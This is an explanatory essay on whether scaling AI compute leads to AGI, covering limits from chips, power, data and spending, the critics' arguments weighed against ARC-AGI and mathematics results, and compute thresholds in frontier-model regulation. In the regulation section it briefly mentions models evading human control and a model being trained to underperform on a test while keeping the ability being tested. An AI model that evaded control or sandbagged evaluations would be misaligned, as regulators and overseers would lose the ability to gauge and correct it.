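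The leading company's share is less certain. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That was about 11% of the world total, near the bottom of the 10% to 40% range in the 2024 forecast. At that share, the world would need almost 180 million chips, which would take until the second half of 2028.

The forecast was right about the bottlenecks in chip production. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory to the processor) limited production in 2025 more than the supply of processors did.

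Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest constraint. Its calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100 chips with an installed capacity of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs 5,000 times the compute, but the power doesn't have to grow as much. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise numbers to double the work done per unit of energy, and training to last three times as long:

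27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts

The study projected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, with the largest runs spread over several sites. Colossus 2 now has about 1.2 gigawatts for its computing hardware, compared with the city of San Diego's average use of about 0.8. The largest site planned for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3. A 6-gigawatt run in 2030 would therefore probably have to combine sites, which the study described as technically feasible. OpenAI's total capacity, spread across many sites, tripled each year to reach 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

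Generating the electricity is easier than delivering it. Companies can build a gas plant in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten, and in 2024 the average wait to connect a new plant to the American grid was five years. Developers avoid these delays by generating power themselves. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposed campuses would have their own off-grid supply. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

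Supplying the power is not prohibitively expensive. Epoch AI estimated that in 2030, building and running the power supply would add about 40% to the cost of the chips. Waiting for approval and equipment is more likely to delay a project than the price of electricity.

### How much text is left

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. The largest training sets known in 2024 had about 15 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained once on the whole web would have 25 trillion parameters and use:

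6 × (25 × 10^12) × (500 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens at the same ratio, but much of the web isn't worth training on. Filtering removed about 85% of the tokens from one well-known collection.

Developers can stretch good text by repeating it. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that training on the same text four times worked almost as well as training on four times as much new text. Later passes add less, and by their fitted formula even endless repetition is equivalent to only about 16 times the original text. If filtering leaves 100 trillion tokens of web text, four passes would be equivalent to about 370 trillion tokens of new text.

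Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens, which together with the repeated text would be nearly enough for the training run. Epoch AI reached this figure by counting each image and each second of video as 22 tokens, but plausible values range from 2 to 290. It's also unclear how much visual data improves a model's reasoning. Data is therefore the most uncertain of the four constraints.

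Synthetic data, which models generate, could remove the data limit if it is good enough. Like reinforcement learning, it works best when answers are easy to check, because developers can then train the next model only on the answers that pass. Epoch AI estimated that producing a whole training set by having a model reason step by step would take about as much compute as the training itself. That would double the total compute needed and set the scaling trend back by only about six months.

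Models trained too heavily on their own output can also get worse, a problem known as model collapse. Patel's sceptic adds that new ideas have no test of success like winning a game of Go, so the model gets no signal about which of its ideas were good. The sceptic also said in 2023 that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning increases a model's underlying abilities. Reasoning models have since made that claim hard to defend for mathematics and programming, but it is still somewhat plausible for subjects where answers can't be checked reliably.

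Based on these estimates, a shortage of text is unlikely to stop scaling before 2030. However, training with the loss-based figure of 10^35 FLOP would require over a thousand times the text on the indexed web.

### Whether spending has to slow down

Money is the constraint that rapid growth runs into most predictably. According to the 2024 study, spending on the largest training runs had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar doubled every two years, and training runs became 20% longer each year:

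2.5 × 1.41 × 1.2 ≈ 4.2

Most of the fourfold yearly growth in training compute thus came from rising budgets. Budgets can't outgrow the economy forever, and companies don't want to train one model for years while methods improve. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, say 3% a year, and training runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow by:

1.03 × 1.41 ≈ 1.46

A hundredfold increase would then take 12 years instead of a little over three.

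Growth in AI spending may soon become hard to sustain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, and concludes that a large acceleration in the production of compute would require "dramatic economic changes". If spending doubled every year, it would exceed the pay of all the world's workers, about $60 trillion, within six years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. To spend more than their cash flow, they need to borrow, draw on savings or find new investors.

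The cost of a 2030 training run is large but conceivable. Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, or $32,000 per H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's projection for Hyperion implies about $15,000 per H100-equivalent. At the lower price, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $300 billion. Patel's believer points out that British railway investment reached 7% of national output in 1847. The same share of today's world economy would be about $8 trillion a year, enough for AI spending to double three more times.

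Developers could also use a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so both are probably increasing their share. They can do this only until they have most of the chips. They also need many of their chips to serve paying customers, whose demand appears to be growing much faster than supply.

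Optimists reply that AI could make the economy grow faster. If AI can replace human labour, it makes sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture part of that $60 trillion, and Epoch AI notes that standard economic models then predict growth at least ten times as fast. This is a good reason to expect investment to continue after AI can do most work, but a weaker reason to expect enough investment beforehand, because investors have to pay for the last stage of development before they know that it will succeed. Revenue from less capable systems can fund part of that stage. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still considers it feasible for growth to stay on trend until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

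Aschenbrenner accepted that the rapid growth would end, and concluded that AGI would probably arrive either within about a decade or much later. If developers train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, and efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, the run will be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is within a factor of three of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Her long-horizon anchor would still be almost a thousand times higher. If compute then grew only 1.46-fold a year, reaching that anchor would take about five years with efficiency still tripling annually, and about 18 years with no further efficiency gains.

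## Abilities that scaling is said to leave out

The fourth premise of the argument for scaling is that existing methods can learn every ability needed for AGI. In a survey published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large society of AI researchers, asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that the survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academic and 19% corporate.

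The 76% may represent fewer people than the sample size suggests, because respondents chose which themes to answer. AAAI (2025) reports that 31% of them answered the questions on embodied AI and 36% answered those for another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents about 110 to 130 people. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have pictured a larger GPT-4, while others may have included the reasoning models that OpenAI had introduced only months earlier. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most respondents thought neural networks would need a lot of older, symbolic AI to match human intelligence.

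The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the abilities that the panel behind the survey thought were missing: long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. The survey answers predate nearly all of the results below. Several well-known critics have argued in detail that models have one or more of these gaps, and some made predictions that can be tested on 2026 models.

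### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued in talks from 2023 that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays acceptable is then:

(1 − e)^n

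This shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix it.

The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that the model can't correct an error once it has made one. The last assumption matters most. An argument of 1,000 steps with a 1% chance of error at each step succeeds 0.004% of the time if no errors are corrected. If the model corrects 95% of its errors (an invented figure), 0.05% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the argument succeeds 61% of the time.

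Reasoning models do go back and correct themselves, and by 2026 they were writing mathematical proofs far longer than LeCun's formula would allow at any plausible error rate. The argument has therefore failed to prove that such models can't work, but it still gives reason for concern about long tasks in which mistakes are hard to notice. A wrong assumption in a business plan, for example, may go unnoticed for a year, whereas a proof checker rejects a false step at once.

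### The physical world

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about how the world works. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that if you push the table, the object moves with it, but he believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

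He later put the argument in numbers. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × (2 × 10^7) ≈ 10^15 bytes

A training set of 10^13 tokens, at about 2 bytes each, comes to 2 × 10^13 bytes, around 50 times less than the visual input. But most visual input is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to reason well without sight. The number of bytes is therefore a poor measure of how much a learner can get from the data.

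LeCun's remedy is to train networks on video to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, instead of every pixel. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, chaired by Alan Mackworth, argues that watching video doesn't teach a system how to act either. On that view, common sense comes only from interaction, because an agent that acts can test its ideas about causes. The chapter describes a body as sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning causal models, and reports no intrinsic obstacle so far to embodied agents with human-level performance.

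Results in robotics support both approaches to some extent. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model of the kind LeCun favors, on over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using the model then picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new settings with a success rate of 65% to 80%. The same year the company Physical Intelligence built a robot controller, π0.5, on top of a pretrained vision and language model, and its robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Both systems were much less reliable than a person at housework.

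How much this matters for the fourth premise depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means the ability to do most intellectual work, a model could qualify without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun's argument then counts against the premise only if people rely on physical understanding in their intellectual work and models can't get enough of that understanding from text, images and simulations. Engineers may well rely on physical understanding in their work, though tax lawyers probably don't.

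### Reasoning with symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks are good at learning associations but bad at learning rules that apply to any value of a variable. GPT-3's failures on longer sums fit this description. Marcus expected larger networks to remain unreliable for this reason and wanted developers to combine them with systems that manipulate symbols explicitly.

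In 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that become harder as pieces are added. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of disks, even though the same simple procedure solves every size. Marcus took this as strong support for his position. Critics replied that the shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out in one answer. Models could often write a program that solves the puzzle when asked. The critics' reply is a good one for the largest puzzles but weaker for those with about ten disks, which need 1,023 moves.

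ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar games. The model creates its own shorthand for the positions of objects and the rules of the game, then uses it to write plans as ordered lists of operations. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds explicit symbolic models of a world, and says the key question is how robust this ability is.

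Marcus is right that symbols turned out to be useful. But the argument was also about whether designers have to add symbolic machinery to a network. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody at OpenAI wrote the shorthand into Astra, and the model seems to have learned to use it in training. If so, the result is evidence that designers don't have to add it. Systems that also use a code interpreter or a proof checker are closer to the hybrid that Marcus proposed. In a separate test with such tools, Astra wrote its own programs for each game, including one that found routes through a maze and another that modelled moving guards.

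OpenAI has published little about how Astra works. Its *GPT-6 Astra* says only that the model combines years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Marcus also complains about this, but it is a problem for supporters of scaling too. If the model contains a component that no amount of compute could have replaced, its success isn't evidence for the fourth premise.

In late 2024, Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and learning almost any new video game within hours. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

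### Adapting to new problems

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, distinguishes skill from intelligence. Developers can give a system almost any skill with enough practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

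Chollet argued that pretrained models retrieve and blend patterns from their training text, so making them larger should help little with problems unlike anything in that text. Each task in his first test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Language and factual knowledge don't help. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% despite its size, while people consistently score above 95%.

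An early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a test created by François Chollet, who called the result "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether the score showed intelligence in o3 or a weakness in the test.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first ARC-AGI test. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored 3.0% that May and that scores below 5% are probably noise. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, used this score as evidence against AGI arriving very soon. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December.

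ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only 1/15 of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, in twice the human number of actions, would score 1.7%. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%.

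The table combines these figures with those in ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard-setup figure in the last row comes from a November review by Mowshowitz.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
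| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup over an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers fit such setups to each model. ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup makes comparisons fair, but it now reports results from both.

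The adapted setup contains no hints about the games, so the 100% score is a valid measure of what the whole system can do. The standard score is a better measure of how well a model decides what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it, beating GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the ARC scores settle

The scores refute the claim that systems built on language models can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded from an early trial of ARC-AGI-3 that systems which do well on static puzzles can't learn on their own. Six months later, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and acknowledged that they no longer were. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera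 previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

This was a considerable change from 2024, when he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because language models drew attention away from other research. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, still presented the remark as a critique of the industry a month after Astra came out.

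Chollet's narrower claim about pretraining has held up. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the newest models did poorly on the 2019 test when they answered without reasoning at length. The scores therefore support a scaling hypothesis that includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and are evidence against one that relies on predicting text alone.

Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar tasks. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the test's code for colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers by computer and train on the successful attempts. ARC-AGI-3 uses private games that differ from the public ones to make this harder, but outsiders can't check what OpenAI trained Astra on.

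The human standard, "humans can solve 100%" of the games, is less demanding than it sounds. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize could include it if at least two of them finished. But people were much cheaper than Astra, whose best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

The games are also small, their rules never change, and each has a definite way to win. ARC Prize gives these as reasons for not calling Astra AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Scores on other tests moved much less. Pixel Magazine notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same week that Epoch AI's index ranked Astra clearly first.

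### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematical research is a harder test of novelty, because the training text cannot contain the solution to an open problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof, presented in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

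These results make it implausible that the models only retrieve and recombine what people have already worked out, unless "recombine" also describes most of what mathematicians do. The results also weaken Marcus's argument about symbols, because a long proof is one of the purest examples of reasoning with symbols. OpenAI had the local smoothing proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, one day after its models found it.

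*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions better than any other subject, so success there doesn't refute Chollet's current position. It is also little evidence of whether models can automate fields in which experts disagree over what a good answer is, or decide which problems are worth posing.

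### Imitation and experience

In September 2025, Rich Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that large language models are the wrong place to start, which surprised many people who had read his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a prediction of them. Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks an agent learns by acting and seeing what happens. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say next but doesn't predict the consequences of its own actions, so it can't find out from the results that it was wrong. He considers reliance on human text another case of researchers building human knowledge into their systems, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that rely on it.

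One reply is that developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and learns from the result. Much of the progress since 2024 came from this stage, which supports Sutton's view that experience is valuable. His claim that imitation is not a good preparation for it is less convincing, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and developers get one by pretraining on text.

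In the July 2025 trial version of ARC-AGI-3, the leading entry was StochasticGoose, a small network that learned each game by reinforcement learning and used no language model. It scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. Fourteen months later, a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text scored 99.9%. The comparison is rough, because the games were different and far more money went into the second system. But if human text were a poor foundation for learning from experience, one would expect the pretraining to have hurt the second system's performance, and it evidently didn't.

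Sutton also points out that animals keep learning all their lives. Reinforcement learning in its present form doesn't give models this ability, because developers run it before release and then fix the parameters.

### Learning on the job

Patel's own doubts centred on whether language models can learn on the job. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that people are valuable employees less because of raw intellect than because they build up context, notice their own failures and improve with practice. A language model starts every session with the same parameters. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away when they make a mistake and writing instructions for the next beginner. He argued that no instructions would be good enough. Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work.

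He had been more optimistic about the broader question in 2023. In *Will scaling work?*, he gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptics were right about language models and anything like them.

Developers can't simply train a model continuously. Each example changes the parameters only slightly, so a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times in different forms, and training on new material tends to damage older abilities. A model can't learn Copernicus's theory from one copy of his book. By contrast, the sceptic in Patel's 2023 debate describes a child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system and immediately sees the night sky differently.

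Models instead learn within the prompt, helped by notes and summaries. In the two ARC setups, at the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes and 98.6% when the system kept more of the history. The notes evidently lost a good deal, which is Patel's point about the saxophone, even though people can solve most of these games in a few minutes. But the adapted setup, which kept more history, recovered almost all of what was lost without changing any parameters.

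Models can do longer tasks in the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used only images of the screen to complete *Pokémon FireRed*, a video game that takes people tens of hours. There is much less public evidence about tasks longer than that. Jobs last for years, and an employee who has been at a company for two years knows a great deal that was never written down. The most important open question about the fourth premise is whether notes and summaries can replace such knowledge or whether models need a new kind of memory.

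### Sample efficiency

People also learn from far less material than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words by the age of 20. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 11 trillion words, or about 70,000 times as many.

Supporters of scaling answer that evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn isn't a blank network. If pretraining corresponds partly to evolution, the fair comparison is how quickly a trained model and a person each learn something new. On that measure, Astra now beats most people at small games. ARC Prize also observed something like sudden insight, in that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood how a game works.

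Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sees a more fundamental problem. He told Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalize dramatically worse than people. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He thought the second would probably have the better career. In his view, the models are a more extreme version of the first student, which explains why they can do brilliantly on tests and still keep reintroducing the same two bugs.

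Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a return to research with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. Soon afterwards he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

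The proofs of 2026 weaken the comparison with the two students, because solving a famous open problem is what one would have expected of the second student. They don't settle whether the comparison holds, since OpenAI's models may have practised far more mathematics than any person could. A clearer test would give a model and a novice the same small amount of practice in a field new to both, then compare how well they do related work.

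### Refuted claims and reworded ones

Some of these predictions were specific and turned out to be false. A model trained mainly on text learned what happens to an object on a moving table. Errors did not make long reasoning impossible. Systems based on language models learned to handle unfamiliar puzzles and games, and used fewer moves than people.

Critics changed other claims as the evidence came in. Chollet's objection, for instance, was first about adaptation in general and is now about adaptation in fields without exact feedback. His foundation published the new version in March 2026, before Astra passed the foundation's test. There is nothing wrong with revising a claim, and the new version is worth taking seriously if some possible result would count against it. The table lists such results for the versions that remain.

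| Critic | Claim that remains | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Models built on text can't plan well in the physical world | A robot controlled by such a model does unfamiliar housework as reliably as a person |
| Marcus | Neural networks alone stay unreliable | A model without outside tools makes no more errors in open-ended work than a careful professional |
| Chollet | Reasoning models need prior knowledge of a field and exact feedback | A model quickly becomes good at a field that offers neither |
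| Sutton and Patel | A model with fixed parameters can't learn a job as people do | Such a model, using only notes and summaries, improves over a year as much as a new employee |
| Sutskever | Scaling will bring steady gains, but something important will be missing | None that he has specified |

Sutskever's claim is the hardest to test because it is compatible with almost any improvement short of AGI. The strong scaling hypothesis, as Branwen stated it, has the same weakness.

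## What a frontier model is and why compute was chosen to define it

Lawmakers must act before they know whether scaling leads to AGI. Several have relied on a weaker claim, that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and may therefore be more dangerous. They want the few developers of such models to test them, report what they find and protect the models from theft, without burdening the many people who train harmless models.

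A law can't use the results of safety tests to decide who has to run the tests. Some duties also have to begin during training, because a thief could copy the parameters before anyone has tested the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) therefore argued that a developer should be able to tell at the planning stage whether the law will apply. That favours a definition based on how a developer builds the model over one based on what the finished model can do. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

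### Three definitions of a frontier model

The loosest definition of a frontier model compares it with the best models of its day. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, used the term for general models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". At the time, these were mainly the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by AI companies, counts a general model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

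Relative definitions stay current as the technology improves, but they are awkward in law. A developer can't know before training how its model will compare with rivals' unreleased ones, and one company's release can change another company's legal duties. They would also cover the most capable models even if those were harmless, and would stop covering a dangerous model once enough others surpassed it.

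Anderljung and colleagues instead define frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities posing severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They write "could" because many of the duties they propose apply before anyone knows whether a model has such abilities. This definition comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to predict which planned models would meet it, and they acknowledged that it was too imprecise for regulation. Some of them preferred a definition covering any development that goes beyond existing abilities.

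The third definition classes a model as frontier if its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold, partly because clearly exempting models below it would reassure small and academic developers.

GPT-4, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, shows how far the definitions can diverge:

| Definition | GPT-4 in 2023 | GPT-4 in December 2026 |
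|---|---|---|
| Matches the best models of the day | Yes | No |
| Outperforms every other model in wide use for a year | Yes | No |
| Could have severely dangerous abilities | Probably not | Probably not |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | No | No |

The third row follows Anderljung and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not appear to have such abilities, though the next generation might. GPT-4 stopped counting as a frontier model under the Forum's definition by May 2025 at the latest, a year after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4o. But its training compute is fixed, so it will always be above 10^25 FLOP.

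As frontier models use more compute, a fixed threshold gradually stops distinguishing them from other models. The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which was about half of GPT-4's compute in 2023 and is now about 1% of GPT-6 Astra's. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass this threshold in the coming months.

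A model can also perform near the frontier while falling below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built by further training Qwen3.5, an open model. They call it a frontier model because it averaged 78.5% on their tests, one point behind Claude Opus 4.8, though it was much worse at coding. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Assuming it was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Thomson Reuters then trained it for three weeks on at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which could have added about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed with 8-bit numbers. The total would be about half the threshold.

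### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute as a legal measure. It lists six useful properties of compute, two of which depend on the scaling relation.

The most important reason for using compute is that it correlates with a model's ability and risk. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. The first two of these claims are also the first two premises of the argument for scaling. For the third, Heim and Koessler reason that people can misuse a more capable model for worse purposes, and that more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more.

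None of the links is perfect, and the errors add up. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The third link is especially weak because risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

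Scaling also makes a compute threshold hard to evade. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect. But if the developer cuts compute and keeps the same method, the model gets worse. Better methods do let a developer build a more capable model while staying below the threshold. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion, but a regulator may not care about the difference.

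The other four properties would hold even if scaling stopped working:

- **Compute can be known in advance.** Large runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total from the planned number of parameters and tokens.
- **It is cheap to measure.** The result is a single number, and it doesn't go out of date as tests do when models start to score close to 100%.
- **Outsiders can check it.** A company that rents out chips can confirm how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. This works less well when the developer owns the data centre.
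- **It tracks cost.** A high enough threshold applies only to developers with a lot of money, who can also afford to comply.

These four properties make compute convenient, but the electricity used in training has nearly the same advantages, and nobody would regulate models by electricity use unless it indicated how dangerous the models were. The appeal of the last property, exempting small developers, also depends partly on scaling, because the exemption is safe only if their models are less dangerous.

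Heim and Koessler also compare compute with other measures, in what they call a first-pass ranking:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Tests of ability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
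| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks | High | High | No |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Compute was chosen over better indicators of risk in this table because most of them aren't available before training, and the one that is, an estimate of the risk itself, is hard to make well. The number of parameters is available before training, but a mixture-of-experts design can raise it greatly without a matching gain in ability. Test scores are unavailable before training and can also change with a small change in the wording of a question, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

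The ratings are Heim and Koessler's judgements from 2024. They warned that compute would become a worse measure if pretraining mattered less to a model's final abilities, and they expected any such change to be gradual. OpenAI released its first reasoning models two months later.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should be only an "initial filter". Crossing it should lead to closer scrutiny, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, similarly calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

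A compute threshold can be a reasonable way to choose which models to test, even if most models above it are harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 5 are dangerous, and that 30 models exceed the threshold, including 4 of the dangerous ones. Evaluators could then find 4 of the 5 dangerous models by testing only 3% of the releases. The threshold would be a poor basis for banning models, however, because 26 of the 30 models above it (87%) are harmless.

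Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures should trigger light, provisional duties, and that heavier or permanent duties should depend on better evidence. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold might have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The developer might also have to protect the model's parameters from theft as a precaution, but should be allowed to relax that protection if the model turns out to be safe. Other laws already work this way. For example, the European Union requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society, whether or not anyone has shown that a particular platform is harmful.

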